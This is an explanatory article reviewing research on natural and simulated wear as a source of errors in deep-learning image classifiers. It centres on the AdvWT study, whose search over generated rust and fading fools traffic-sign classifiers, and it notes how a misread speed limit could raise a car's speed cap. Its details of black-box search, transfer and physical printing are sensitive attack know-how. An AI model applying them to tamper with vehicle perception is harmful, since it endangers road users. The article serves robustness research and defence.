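# Natural damage to everyday objects as a weakness of deep-learning vision systems

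## What counts as natural damage and why it can mislead a classifier

After years beside a road, a speed-limit sign fades in the sun, cracks, rusts and collects dirt. Drivers can usually still read the "50" on it, but an image classifier, a program that recognises signs in camera pictures, may put it in the wrong class. Irshad, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Wear and Tear*, printed a worn-looking "50" sign, photographed it with a phone indoors and outdoors from several distances and angles, and got wrong answers from a trained sign classifier. A program, not weather, had created the damage, trying many versions until one produced an error.

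Natural damage is change in an object's appearance caused by use, weather, dirt or age, without anyone intending to mislead a machine. Irshad and colleagues define it a little more narrowly, as wear from surroundings such as sunlight, rain and dust, which fits a road sign better than a dropped phone. They suggest that the same weakness may affect the recognition of fractured phone screens, faded documents, muddy animals, rotten fruit and dusty faces. The systems are deep neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values that a computer sets by training on examples.

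### From pixels to an answer

A computer stores a colour photograph as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). A picture 256 pixels square holds 196,608 of them. The network passes these numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds up the products, applies a simple nonlinear rule and passes the results to the next layer. Early layers tend to respond to edges and patches of colour, and later ones to larger arrangements such as the loop of a digit. The last layer produces one score, or "logit", per class, so a network for fourteen kinds of sign always produces fourteen scores.

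A formula called softmax then turns the scores into confidences that add up to one. If $\phi_g(x)$ is the score of class $g$ for image $x$, the confidence in that class is

$$p(g \mid x) = \frac{e^{\phi_g(x)}}{\sum_j e^{\phi_j(x)}}$$

and the network's answer is the class with the highest confidence. Suppose a small network knows only three signs, and wear takes one point off the score for "50" and adds one to the score for "80". (The numbers are invented for the example.)

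| Class | Score, clean sign | Confidence, clean sign | Score, worn sign | Confidence, worn sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.0 | 78.6% | 5.0 | 35.9% |
| 80 | 4.5 | 17.5% | 5.5 | 59.2% |
| 30 | 3.0 | 3.9% | 3.0 | 4.9% |

The answer changes from "50" to "80", with a confidence of almost 60 per cent in the new answer. The ratio of two confidences is $e$ raised to the difference of their scores. That difference went from +1.5 to −0.5, so the odds of "50" against "80" fell from about 4.5 to 1 to about 0.6 to 1. Damage that lowered all three scores by the same amount would change nothing, so to change the answer it has to lower the right class's score relative to a rival's.

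The formula also has no output for "this sign is unreadable". Unless the designers add such a class or a separate check, the confidences add up to one however bad the picture is, and the classifier picks whichever class has the highest confidence.

### Collected, simulated and searched damage

An adversarial example is an input chosen because it makes a model err while a person still reads it correctly. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, Buckner (2020) describes the standard case, in which researchers altered a photograph of a panda with a pattern too faint for people to see, and the network labelled the result a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence. Other researchers put decals on a real stop sign, which was then misclassified as a yield sign.

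Studies of worn objects use pictures with quite different origins, and treating them as the same causes much confusion. Collected damage means photographs of objects actually damaged by use or exposure. Simulated damage is damage that a program or a generative model (a network trained to produce new images) draws onto a picture of a clean object. Searched damage is simulated damage that a computer has selected from many candidates because it makes a given model err. The printed "50" sign is an example of searched damage.

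The choice can change the result almost beyond recognition. In the tests by Irshad and colleagues, an ordinary sign classifier got 90.1 per cent of really damaged signs right. On searched damage, undefended classifiers in the same study scored below 5 per cent. Both figures can be correct, since they answer different questions. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, wrote the two questions down side by side. For a classifier $f$, an image $x$ and its correct label $y$, average-case robustness is

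$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\big[P(f(c(x)) = y)\big]$$

where $c$ is an alteration drawn from a collection $C$ roughly as often as it occurs in the world. Worst-case robustness is

$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_p < b} P(f(x+\delta) = y)$$

where $\delta$ is whichever small change, within a size limit $b$, does the most harm. Searched damage is a relative of the second formula, with a different set of allowed changes (the "perturbation set"): the result has to look like wear, and it need not be small. A photograph of a rusty sign taken on an ordinary street says something about the first.

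It is unclear which of these inputs should be called "adversarial" when there is no adversary. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, says he coined the term "adversarial examples" but concedes that it has no standard definition. The definition he prefers depends on an attacker's intention. The change need not be small or invisible, and the attack need not succeed, since otherwise an "error rate on adversarial examples" would always be 100 per cent. *SoK* (2024), an attempt to systematise the field, does require success, and also requires that someone specifically crafted the input to cause the error. *MagNet* (2017) excludes natural inputs because no classifier is perfect, and a natural picture it gets wrong is simply a test error.

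On any of these definitions, neither a weathered sign that a camera happens to pass nor randomly simulated damage is an adversarial example, even if the classifier gets it wrong. Only searched damage qualifies, because the program looks for damage that fools the classifier, as an attacker would, even when the people running it only want to test their own system. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) emphasizes who supplied the input rather than any special property of it. Taken literally, this leads to the odd but coherent result that a rusted sign is adversarial if a saboteur picks it out and bolts it to a post, but not if a neglectful road authority left it there.

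In a well-known use of the term "natural adversarial examples", Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) applied it to photographs that nobody had altered. For their paper *Natural Adversarial Examples*, they downloaded pictures from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr and ran them through two versions of ResNet-50, a common network. They kept only the pictures that both versions got wrong, with neither giving the correct class more than 15 per cent confidence. Then they limited how often any one confusion could appear and picked clear images by hand. For dragonflies, the network filter cut 81,413 photographs to 8,925, the limit on repeated confusions cut those to 1,452, and selection by hand left 80.

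ImageNet-A has 7,500 images in 200 classes. DenseNet-121, a network that was not used in the filtering, classified about 2 per cent of them correctly, while the graduate students who built the set got roughly 90 per cent right by their own estimate. The pictures are natural, but they are called "adversarial" because they were selected for fooling a classifier, so the 2 per cent does not show how often a network fails on dragonflies in general. Similarly, a collection of worn signs that fool a classifier would not show how often worn signs do so.

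(An earlier paper, *Are Facial Attributes Adversarially Robust?* (2016), had used "natural adversarial image" for something else again: a misclassified picture that an imperceptible change would put right. The term needs a second look wherever it appears.)

The strongest models now correctly classify most of the photographs in ImageNet-A, which showed real weaknesses shared by networks in 2019. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) found that many older classifiers scored close to zero on it, and that accuracy rose rapidly once models passed 80 per cent on ordinary ImageNet, the large photo collection from which ImageNet-A takes its classes. The model in *DINOv3* (2025) reached 86.9 per cent on ImageNet-A, and a competitor, PEcore, reached 89.0 per cent.

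### Why damage changes the answer

Some damage removes evidence that a classifier uses. Fading reduces the contrast between a digit and its background, and mud can hide part of the digit. The score for the correct class then falls, and another class that depends less on the missing part can overtake it. How much evidence is lost depends on which features the network was using. After looking through tens of thousands of candidate pictures, Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that classifiers may rely too heavily on colour, texture and the backgrounds that often accompany an object. A network that has learned to recognise a stop sign mainly as a large red area loses much more when the red fades than a person who knows the sign by its shape and lettering.

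Damage can also add evidence for the wrong class. A crack is a thin dark line, like a pen stroke, so one running down the open side of a "3" can make it resemble an "8". Hendrycks and colleagues found that thin radiating lines in undamaged photographs also seemed to make networks more likely to predict "harvestman", a long-legged relative of the spider. They didn't test cracked objects, but broken glass has many such lines.

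Damage can also mislead a classifier by moving an image away from the training data. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) deals with covariate shift, in which the distribution of images, $P(X)$, changes while the relation between image and correct answer, $P(Y \mid X)$, stays the same. A worn sign that still means "50" is a good example. Training rewards correct answers on the training images but puts little direct constraint on the scores for images far from them. On Buckner's account, networks behave too linearly on such images, so small differences add up through many layers and produce a confident mistake. High softmax confidence on a badly worn object is therefore weak evidence that the answer is right.

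These mechanisms usually act together. A patch of rust on a sign hides part of a digit, adds a new edge and makes the picture unlike anything in a training set of clean signs. A wrong answer alone isn't enough to identify which of the three caused it.

A classifier's answer about a damaged object can only be a mistake if there is still a right answer. Damage is label-preserving when the correct answer is unchanged and a person can still give it. When the damage is real, someone can often check the correct answer, for example that a sign left the factory as a "50". This is harder with generated images because, as Buckner points out, there is usually no fact about what they "really" depict. A simulated worn sign gets its label from the clean picture it was made from, but if the program has painted a convincing "8" where the "3" used to be, a classifier that answers "80" is arguably right. So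 it matters whether anyone asked people to read the simulated signs, and not only whether they look realistic.

### Damage by physical process

Much of the image-quality literature sorts defects by how they look. In *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) argue that this is not enough, and they record the cause separately from the visible effect. They give the example of blur, which can look similar whether it comes from poor focus, a moving camera or smoothing by the camera's software. These kinds of blur differ in where they appear in the picture and how they grow, so a detector that handles one may fail on another.

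Their causes are the environment, the sensor and lens, image processing, and data transfer. That scheme has no category for wear on the object itself, but the same reasoning applies to it. A bleached sign and an overexposed photograph both look washed out, but overexposure brightens the whole frame, while bleaching affects only the sign and can fade one pigment much faster than another. The processes that wear objects fall roughly into the following groups.

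| Process | Contrast | Edges | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fading (sun on paint, ink or dye) | Falls, often unevenly | Stay in place but weaken | Turns paler; some pigments go before others |
| Cracking (glass, paint, plastic) | Rises sharply along the crack | Gains many thin false ones | Mostly unchanged, apart from glare or exposed material |
| Corrosion (metal) | Changes in patches | Loses some, gains ragged ones | Shifts towards brown or orange on steel |
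| Dirt (dust, mud, soot) | Falls under a thin layer | Vanish under a thick layer, which adds its own outline | Shifts towards the colour of the dirt |
| Decay (fruit and other organic matter) | Varies, with dark spots | Soften as the shape sags; wrinkles and mould add new ones | Browns or darkens |

Fading and thin dust mostly remove visual evidence, cracking mostly adds it, and corrosion and thick mud do both. Decay differs somewhat because it changes the object as well as its surface, and for some tasks it also changes the correct answer. A program that names fruit should still label a brown banana as a banana, but a program that grades fruit for sale should detect the browning.

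### What the older benchmarks cover

Researchers were testing classifiers on degraded pictures long before anyone simulated worn signs. The standard set was ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019. It has fifteen kinds of simulated corruption, grouped into noise, blur, weather and digital, each at five strengths. Their summary score divides a model's errors by those of an early network, AlexNet, so AlexNet scores 100 and lower is better. ResNet-50 scored 76.7. In 2025 *DINOv3* listed an ImageNet-C error of 19.6 for its own model and 22.7 for PEcore.

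That is a large improvement, but it is hard to tell what has improved. Li and colleagues showed that collections of pictures scraped from the web already contain blur, noise and compression marks like those in ImageNet-C, so the test is hardly a distribution shift any more for a model trained on them. They built a replacement, LAION-C, from six deliberately artificial distortions, and found that the best models now match or beat the best human observers on it. The results in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) are less reassuring. They tested six large models from OpenAI and Meta on nine kinds of everyday change, such as brightness, contrast and JPEG compression, and found them generally not robust. They measured how far each change moves the model's internal description of an image, which can shift without changing the final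 answer. But they also found that classifiers built on those descriptions became less accurate.

Results on ImageNet-C and LAION-C reveal little about how classifiers handle worn objects. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) noted that ImageNet-C has no occlusions, but mud and rust often hide parts of an object. LAION-C covers objects with stickers and geometric shapes, but its distortions were chosen because they almost never occur in real photographs, where cracked screens and faded signs are common. Billions of web pictures probably include many such objects, while the couple of thousand clean photographs used to train a sign classifier may include none. The same rusty "50" sign can therefore resemble the training data of a web-trained model but be a distribution shift for the sign classifier.

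## Worn traffic signs: the Adversarial Wear and Tear experiment

Irshad and colleagues made the printed "50" sign with a method they call AdvWT ("adversarial wear and tear"). A generative model learns to add wear to photographs of clean signs, and a search program then looks for wear that makes a chosen classifier err. They tested three classifiers in their 2025 preprint and eight in a revised version of February 2026, and published the journal article in *IEEE Transactions on Dependable and Secure Computing* in May 2026.

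In September 2026 the trade magazine Automotive Testing Technology International quoted Hong Joo Lee, one of the researchers, as saying that they chose signs because weather damages them throughout their lifetime and safety depends on reading them correctly. The experiment shows convincingly that a search can find worn-looking signs that fool almost any sign classifier, but it provides much less evidence about how often ordinary wear does so.

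### Learning to draw damage

The researchers collected 4,529 photographs of signs from public datasets and websites, of which 2,272 showed damaged signs and 2,257 showed undamaged ones. The photographs don't have to come in pairs showing the same sign when new and again after years outdoors, which would be very hard to collect. Without pairs, a program has no "correct" worn version of a clean sign to copy, so it has to learn how the damaged group differs from the clean group.

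The experiment used StarGAN-v2, a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN trains two networks against each other. The generator makes pictures, and the discriminator learns to distinguish them from real photographs, so the generator has to keep making pictures that are harder to distinguish. StarGAN-v2 translates pictures from one group to another, here from clean signs to damaged signs and back. It is designed to keep the content of a picture (the sign's shape and symbol) separate from its style (the fading, scratches or dirt).

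The style takes the form of a list of numbers, the damage style code, which tells the generator which damage to draw and how much of it. There are two ways to get one. A network called the style encoder can compute a code from a photograph of a damaged sign, or a mapping network can turn random numbers into a new code. The code then acts on the picture through a step called adaptive instance normalisation. If $h$ stands for the values of one visual feature across the picture, the generator replaces them with

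$$a(s)\,\frac{h-\mu(h)}{\sigma(h)} + b(s)$$

where $\mu(h)$ and $\sigma(h)$ are the mean and standard deviation of those values, and $a(s)$ and $b(s)$ are two numbers computed from the style code $s$. In other words, the generator wipes out the feature's old average and spread and puts in new ones. A small change to the code can therefore alter the whole surface of the sign, which suits fading and grime.

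Training minimises a weighted sum of seven losses, which are numbers that grow when the networks do something undesirable. The style loss has a weight of 2, and the other six each have a weight of 1.

| Loss | What it compares | What it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Style reconstruction | The code given to the generator and the code that the encoder recovers from the finished picture | A generator that ignores the damage requested |
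| Diversity | Two pictures of one sign drawn with different codes (larger differences lower the loss) | The same few scratches on every sign |
| Cycle consistency | The original photograph and the result of translating it to another style and back | Loss of the sign's identity |
| Adversarial | Generated pictures and real photographs, through the discriminator | Damage that looks fake |
| Triplet | Distances between codes from the same group and from different groups | Clean and damaged codes becoming mixed up |
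| KL divergence | The spread of all codes and a standard bell curve | Gaps where a random code would draw nonsense |
| Content preservation | The content of the original and of the translated picture | Changes to the shape or symbol |

The triplet loss is the least obvious of these. It takes a code $s_a$, another code $s_p$ from the same group and a third, $s_n$, from the other group, and computes

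$$\max\big(\lVert s_a-s_p\rVert-\lVert s_a-s_n\rVert+0.1,\;0\big)$$

If two damaged signs have codes 0.50 apart and a clean sign's code is 0.55 away from the first, the loss is 0.05. It drops to zero once the clean sign's code is at least 0.60 away. Training therefore pushes the codes of clean and damaged signs apart, but only until the clean sign's code is 0.1 farther from the first damaged sign's code than the second damaged sign's code is.

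Two of the losses protect the sign's meaning, but only indirectly. Cycle consistency rewards the generator if it can undo the damage, but a network may be able to recover a "50" from traces that a driver wouldn't notice. The content loss measures how much the picture has changed overall, so it may barely register the few small strokes that turn a "3" into an "8". During training, neither a person nor a second classifier checks whether the worn sign still has the same meaning as the clean one.

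### Searching for damage that causes an error

The search begins once the generator is trained. The program takes an image of a clean sign and turns random numbers into a starting style code. The generator uses this code to produce a worn version of the sign, and the classifier outputs a label for the worn sign and a confidence score for that label.

The program then tries 30 variations on the starting code. For a strength $\alpha$, each number $s_i$ in the code may move anywhere between

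$$s_i-\alpha|s_i| \quad\text{and}\quad s_i+\alpha|s_i|$$

At the lowest strength, 0.1, a number that starts at 2 can end up between 1.8 and 2.2. The generator draws 30 versions of the sign, and the classifier scores them. If any version changes the answer, the search stops and returns it. Otherwise the program keeps the version that lowered the confidence most, raises the strength by 0.1 and tries another 30 around that version. The search ends without success after 15 rounds, at a strength of 1.5, when a number that starts the round at 2 can end up anywhere between −1 and 5.

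The program needs the classifier's scores but not its gradients, which describe how each score would respond to a tiny change in the input. It could therefore run against a system whose inner workings are secret, as long as the system returns confidence scores with its answer. A full search takes 450 classifications, which a computer can do quickly.

Since every round starts from the best version so far, the changes can build up. The limit of 1.5 applies to each round, not to the total distance from the starting damage. Codes far from those used in training may produce marks unlike any real rust or dirt. Irshad and colleagues measured part of this trade-off with the structural similarity index, a standard score for how closely two pictures match. As they allowed stronger changes, more attacks succeeded, but the worn sign looked less like the clean one.

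In the 2025 preprint's pseudocode, the search counts as successful when the classifier's prediction differs from its prediction on the starting worn sign, which the researchers assume was correct. If the starting damage had already made the classifier read a "50" as an "80", the search as written would accept any prediction other than "80", including the correct "50". The actual program may well check the true label, since the accuracy figures that the researchers report separately agree closely with the success rates. But because of the assumption, readers can't tell how often the starting damage fools the classifier before any search, which would be very useful to know.

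### How often the search succeeded

The researchers attacked classifiers trained on two sets of traffic-sign images. Hybrid has 14 classes, with 2,199 training images and 604 test images. GTSRB-HQ, a selection of the better images from a German collection, has 10 classes, with 1,504 training images and 309 test images. The preprint reports the attack success rate for two sizes of ResNet and for ViT-32, a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and processes the relations between them.

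| Classifier attacked | Success on GTSRB-HQ | Success on Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 99.68% | 96.20% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.21% | 85.76% |
| ViT-32 | 83.80% | 86.30% |

A rate of 99.68 per cent means the search failed on one test image out of 309. Across all eight classifiers in the revised version, the success rate averaged 91.41 per cent on one dataset and 93.32 per cent on the other. According to Automotive Testing Technology International, the search was nearly perfect against small networks such as ResNet-18 and MobileNet and still worked well against transformers.

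These rates depend partly on the upper limit on strength, which Irshad and colleagues chose so that the search would reach about 98 per cent success on the test set. A lower limit would have meant lighter damage and fewer successes. This choice is acceptable in a demonstration of what a search can do, but it makes "over 90 per cent" a poor measure of how fragile sign classifiers are.

On GTSRB-HQ, the average successful attack on an ordinary classifier took 31.53 queries (pictures submitted to the classifier), just over one round of 30. Most of these attacks must therefore have ended very early, while the program could still change each number in the code by only 10 or 20 per cent. Apparently the starting damage, which nobody had chosen for its effect on the classifier, was already enough, or nearly enough, to cause an error on most signs. Attacks on hybrid signs took longer, averaging 166.57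 queries, or between five and six rounds.

This makes it important to know what random damage does by itself. The natural control is to draw one random style code per sign, skip the search and count the errors. The search begins by classifying such a picture, so the researchers would already have had the data for this control, but the main text does not report it. If random damage fooled the classifier on 5 per cent of signs, the attack's success would be due almost entirely to the search, whereas a figure of 60 per cent would mean that the generator draws damage so heavy or strange that the search adds little.

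### Other attacks and other classifiers

The revised version compares AdvWT with three attacks that use light and disappear when the light is gone. AdvLaser shines a laser beam on the sign and may need dim surroundings. AdvShadow casts a shadow on the sign, so it needs enough light for the shadow to show. AdvRefLight uses a bright reflection and varies its position, shape and pattern.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because some attacks can change the sign more than others. A shadow of simple shape darkens one region of the sign, while a style code can fade the paint, add cracks and spread dirt at once. If AdvWT fools more classifiers, some of the advantage surely comes from how much more of the picture it can change. Testing whether wear itself is especially effective would require comparing attacks that alter the sign equally, or that make it equally hard to read.

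The researchers also tested whether a sign made to fool one classifier also fools others, which is called transfer. This matters because an attacker usually can't run hundreds of queries on the classifier in someone else's car, but could train a substitute and attack that. AdvWT had the highest average transfer in most combinations tested, although reflected light did better in one case.

They read this as a strength of the method, but the figures suggest the signs were simply so damaged that most classifiers struggle with them, whichever one guided the search. On Hybrid, five of the eight substitute classifiers led to nearly the same transfer rates. If the search were finding damage that exploits the peculiarities of one network, some substitutes should have led to clearly higher rates than others.

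It isn't proof, because the classifiers for a given dataset all learned from the same training images, around two thousand of them for Hybrid, and may well share the same weaknesses. The search could then find similar damage whichever substitute it used. Running randomly damaged signs through all eight classifiers would help here too. If those signs fooled the classifiers about as often as the transferred ones did, the search would have added nothing to the transfer.

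(The revised version also contains a slip that matters to anyone reusing its numbers. For unaltered signs from Hybrid, in the row labelled "Benign", it prints an average of 15.23, but the entries in that row average 9.62.)

### Whether people could still read the signs

This kind of attack is supposed to fool a machine without affecting people. The researchers asked 32 people to rate how natural pictures of signs looked, from 1 (highly unrealistic) to 5 (highly realistic), with ten pictures for each method. Real signs averaged 4.17, signs with AdvWT's simulated wear 3.66, and signs with AdvShadow's simulated shadows 1.66.

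But nobody asked these people to read the signs. A photograph of a sign so rusty that its number has vanished could get a perfect 5 for realism, since such signs exist. The study therefore provides good evidence that the damage looks realistic, but no direct evidence that it is label-preserving.

This gap affects every success rate in the study, because some of the counted errors may be on signs that no driver could read either, or on signs whose digits the generator has redrawn. The search makes both more likely, because it is designed to lower confidence in the original class, and destroying the number does that very effectively.

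The missing experiment would be inexpensive. Researchers could show people each worn sign for a second or two, have them choose from the same 14 classes as the classifier, and count only the signs people identify correctly. The attack's success rate would presumably fall, but it is hard to guess how far. The drop could be a few points if the generator usually leaves the digits intact, or much larger if it often alters them.

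Other results bear on the question indirectly. The researchers tested an "80" sign with Grad-CAM, a technique that highlights the parts of a picture that most influenced a classifier's answer. On the clean sign, the highlighted area was the centre of the "8". AdvLaser shifted it to unrelated parts of the picture. With AdvWT, it stayed on the important parts of the sign, but the classifier still gave the wrong answer. The classifier was evidently still using the digits, or what was left of them. This result would occur if the wear added misleading marks to a readable digit, but also if it made the "8" unrecognisable to people.

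The revised version also analyses the damage by its position in the picture and by spatial frequency, using a Fourier transform to separate gradual changes across a surface, such as fading, from fine detail, such as scratches. The transform is a good way to describe what an attack adds, but finding out which mark caused an error would require removing a single crack or stain from the picture, leaving the rest unchanged, and running the classifier again.

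### From the screen to a printed sign

To test whether the attack also works outside the computer, Irshad and colleagues printed and photographed the altered "50" sign, along with a clean version for comparison. Printing shifts colours and loses fine detail, and a phone camera changes the picture again, so a fragile pattern might well have stopped working. The pattern on the printed sign still misled the classifier.

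The test covered only one speed limit, and the preprint presents the results as labelled photographs with no overall error rate. The damage was also printed on paper. Real rust is rough and scatters light differently from the paint around it, and a real crack looks different from the side, but a flat print reproduces neither effect. The test establishes that a printed image of damage found by search can fool a classifier through a camera, but it does not show that the same damage on a metal sign would.

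In a separate test, the researchers added simulated fog, snow, blur and brightness changes to worn "80" and "100" signs. The classifier still misread the signs. In the fog example, its confidence in the wrong answer fell from 20 to 14 per cent.

Those confidences are very low. Spreading confidence evenly across Hybrid's 14 classes would give each about 7 per cent, so an answer at 14 or 20 per cent is barely ahead of the others. A system that ignored every reading below, say, 50 per cent would have rejected this one. It would then have had no speed limit for that stretch of road, a milder problem than acting on the wrong limit. The search stops as soon as the answer changes, whether or not the classifier is confident in the new answer, so many of its successes may be as marginal as this one. Attack success rates count marginal and confident errors equally. A more demanding test would count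 only errors above a confidence threshold, or let the classifier reject a sign.

### Defences

The usual defence against adversarial examples is adversarial training. In its standard form, the training program searches for the most harmful version of each image, trains the network on that version and repeats the process as the network changes. This takes a lot of computation. Irshad and colleagues used a less demanding method, applying AdvWT damage at random strengths to half of the training images without searching for the worst case. They then ran the full search against the retrained classifiers.

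| Classifier | Accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy under attack | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid, ordinary training | 96.5% | 4.6% | 166.57 |
| Hybrid, trained on worn signs | 98.0% | 50.7% | 377.37 |
| GTSRB-HQ, ordinary training | 99.6% | 1.3% | 31.53 |
| GTSRB-HQ, trained on worn signs | 99.6% | 36.4% | 388.53 |

The improvement is large, and accuracy on clean signs didn't fall. On Hybrid it rose by about nine test images out of 604. The number of queries may be the better evidence of progress. The average successful attack on GTSRB-HQ now takes about thirteen rounds instead of roughly one, so the search has to go much further from its starting damage to find an error. But the attack still defeats the retrained classifiers on about half of the Hybrid signs and nearly two thirds of the GTSRB-HQ signs.

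Part of the reason is who moves first, which *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* treats as one of the basic rules of any contest between attacker and defender. If an attacker's method ignores the defender's model, as random wear does, it produces a fixed range of inputs that the defender can sample and train on. A search guided by the defender's own scores adapts to each new classifier and looks for whatever mistakes remain. Training on random wear is therefore preparation for an easier test than a search attack, but that easier test is the relevant one for natural weathering, which doesn't adapt to any classifier.

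The revised version also considers purification, where a generative model cleans up an image before the classifier receives it. A common method adds noise to the image and then removes it, which is meant to remove faint adversarial patterns as well. Wear is harder to remove this way because a large patch of rust is not faint, and a model trained on real photographs is unlikely to delete it, since rust appears in such photographs.

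AdvWT can also serve as a more specialised cleaner, because its generator can translate in both directions. The researchers gave it photographs of real damaged signs together with a clean style code, and it produced restored versions. They suggest using this for automated maintenance. The preprint shows examples but doesn't report whether classifiers read the restored signs more accurately. Restoration is also risky because, when rust covers half of a digit, the generator has to fill in the missing part and may produce a sharp, convincing image of the wrong number.

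### Signs that were really damaged

All the figures so far are for computer-generated damage. The researchers also tested classifiers on collected examples of real damage, and this is the most informative experiment in the study for anyone worried about weather rather than sabotage.

| Training | Accuracy on really damaged signs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.1% |
| With common corruptions added | 93.4% |
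| With AdvWT damage added | 95.4% |

The search explains some of the gap between the ordinary classifier's score here and the scores below 5 per cent under attack, since it tests damage patterns until one causes an error. Some of the gap may come from the generator, whose damage could be heavier than the wear on typical roadside signs or could include marks that no real sign has. The random-damage control would show how much the generator contributes. An accuracy near 90 per cent on randomly simulated damage would suggest that the generator is realistic and the search causes the drop, while an accuracy of 40 per cent would mean that the simulated signs are a poor substitute for real ones, however natural they look.

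An accuracy of 90 per cent on damaged signs is too low for a safety system that relies on a single reading. The same kind of classifier gets well over 95 per cent of clean signs right, so wear appears to add errors. However, the photographs of damaged signs may also differ in other ways, such as camera or lighting.

Adding simulated noise, blur and weather effects to half of the training images cut the classifier's error rate on damaged signs by a third, from 9.9 to 6.6 per cent. These common corruptions came from Hendrycks and Dietterich's benchmark, and their types and strengths varied at random. Adding AdvWT damage to half of the images instead cut the error rate by more than half, to 4.6 per cent. It makes sense that training on pictures of worn signs would help a classifier recognise worn signs more than training on generic corruptions would.

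The size of the improvement is uncertain because the main text doesn't give the size of the test set. The three percentages would fit a set of 151 signs, with 136, 141 and 144 correct answers, but they would also fit much larger sets, and nothing indicates that the real one was so small. If it was, the advantage of AdvWT over common corruptions would be only three signs, and a second training run might erase it. With several thousand signs, the same difference of two percentage points would be solid evidence.

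The preprint also doesn't state whether these test signs were separate from the 2,272 damaged signs used to train the generator. If the two sets overlapped, the generator could have passed some features of the test signs to the classifier during training, which would make the 95.4 per cent figure too high.

Even if the result is sound, it isn't clear that the adversarial part of the method contributed to it. A fourth classifier, trained on wear generated from random codes with no search or added perturbation, would have shown whether it did.

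### Whether anyone would attack a sign this way

A person who can reach a road sign with tools has easier ways to cause trouble than computing a pattern of rust. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* raised this objection in 2018 against attacks on street signs in general. An attacker could knock the sign over, put a bag over it or cover it with a picture of another sign. Knocking it over takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle, while a computed pattern may fail on the classifier that a particular car uses.

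If anything, the objection applies more to AdvWT than to stickers. AdvWT produces a picture of a worn sign but not a way to make real paint fade or steel rust in that pattern, so an attacker would have to print the picture and put it up in place of the sign.

One reply is that worn signs attract no attention. A missing sign may be reported within days, while a shabby one can stand for years, and its damage looks like neglect to anyone who investigates. The 2018 paper itself acknowledges that a less noticeable attack may be easier to deny and take longer to detect. Other natural-looking disturbances share this advantage. *Fall Leaf Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification* (Etim and Szefer, 2024) proposed using fallen leaves, which hardly anyone would take for sabotage.

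Another reply is that the damage persists. Lee told Automotive Testing Technology International that, unlike optical attacks, deterioration can last until someone repairs or replaces the object. This is an advantage over using a laser or a shadow, but not over stealing the sign, because a stolen sign also stays missing until someone replaces it. Persistence helps an attacker only if nobody notices the tampering.

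Misreading a sign also has different consequences from missing it. A car that finds no speed limit may keep to the previous one or use a map, but if it reads "80" on a "50" sign, it has a specific wrong instruction. The drivers around it, who read the sign correctly, have no reason to expect what it does next. An attacker who wants that outcome can't achieve it by removing the sign.

The most persuasive reply doesn't depend on an attacker, since signs fade and rust whether or not anyone wishes cars harm. The 2018 paper makes a similar point about signs that blow over in the wind, and adds that designers of self-driving cars already have to build control systems that cope safely with errors in sign detection. It also questions the value of a classifier that resists tiny adversarial changes but does worse on ordinary signs. Training on AdvWT damage avoids that trade-off, since it raised accuracy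 on signs with real damage without lowering accuracy on clean ones.

Irshad and colleagues argue that worn signs are far more common than signs with lasers or shadows on them. This is true of wear in general, but that doesn't show that the particular patterns their search found are common. Without an attacker, what matters is how often ordinary wear causes a mistake. The 90.1 per cent accuracy on collected damage is a much better guide to that than the search's 91 or 93 per cent success rate.

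It also casts doubt on one of their proposals for future work, developing defences that can tell natural wear from adversarial wear. That distinction might help the police, but a car that takes a "50" for an "80" is in the same danger whichever kind of wear caused the mistake. The car has to read the sign correctly or detect that it can't.

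## Worn signs and lane markings in vehicles on the road

Irshad and colleagues gave their classifiers one cropped picture of a sign at a time. A car's camera instead supplies a stream of whole scenes, in which a sign first appears as a few pixels beside the road and grows as the car approaches. Other software then uses the readings to display a number on the dashboard, limit the car's speed or turn the steering wheel. A single wrong reading often never affects these outputs, but some designs can retain it long after the camera stops producing it.

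### From a wrong frame to a wrong action

A car has to find a sign before it can classify it. A detector is a network that searches the whole scene and outputs the position and class of each object. Wear can make a detector miss a sign, an error that can't occur when the image has already been cropped to the sign.

A car has many chances to recognize a sign. According to the figures in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), a camera commonly takes 20 frames a second and a sign stays in view for at least two to five seconds, which makes 40 to 100 frames. Tracking software links the detections from frame to frame and typically keeps an object for up to three seconds after the detector loses it. Repeated frames and tracking help most with errors that come and go, such as those from motion blur or a passing shadow. Rust appears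 in every frame, so the car may well repeat the same mistake in most of them.

A car could catch a misread speed limit sign by checking it against a map with stored limits. Wang and colleagues searched the websites and manuals of the 15 best-selling car brands in the US and found camera-based sign recognition at 13. For 12 of those, the materials didn't mention combining it with maps or other data, though the software may still do so. Radar is little help because it measures the position and speed of objects but can't read paint.

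The consequences of a mistake depend on how the car uses the reading. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) describes the speed rules in Tesla's Autopilot at the time of a fatal crash in 2018. On a road without a centre divider, Autopilot would go at most 5 mph above the speed limit it had detected, or at most 45 mph if it had detected none. A "25" sign too faded to read would have left the maximum speed there at 45 mph, while a "25" misread as "75" would have raised it to 80 mph. On a divided road, neither error would have changed the maximum, which was 90 mph regardless of the detected limit.

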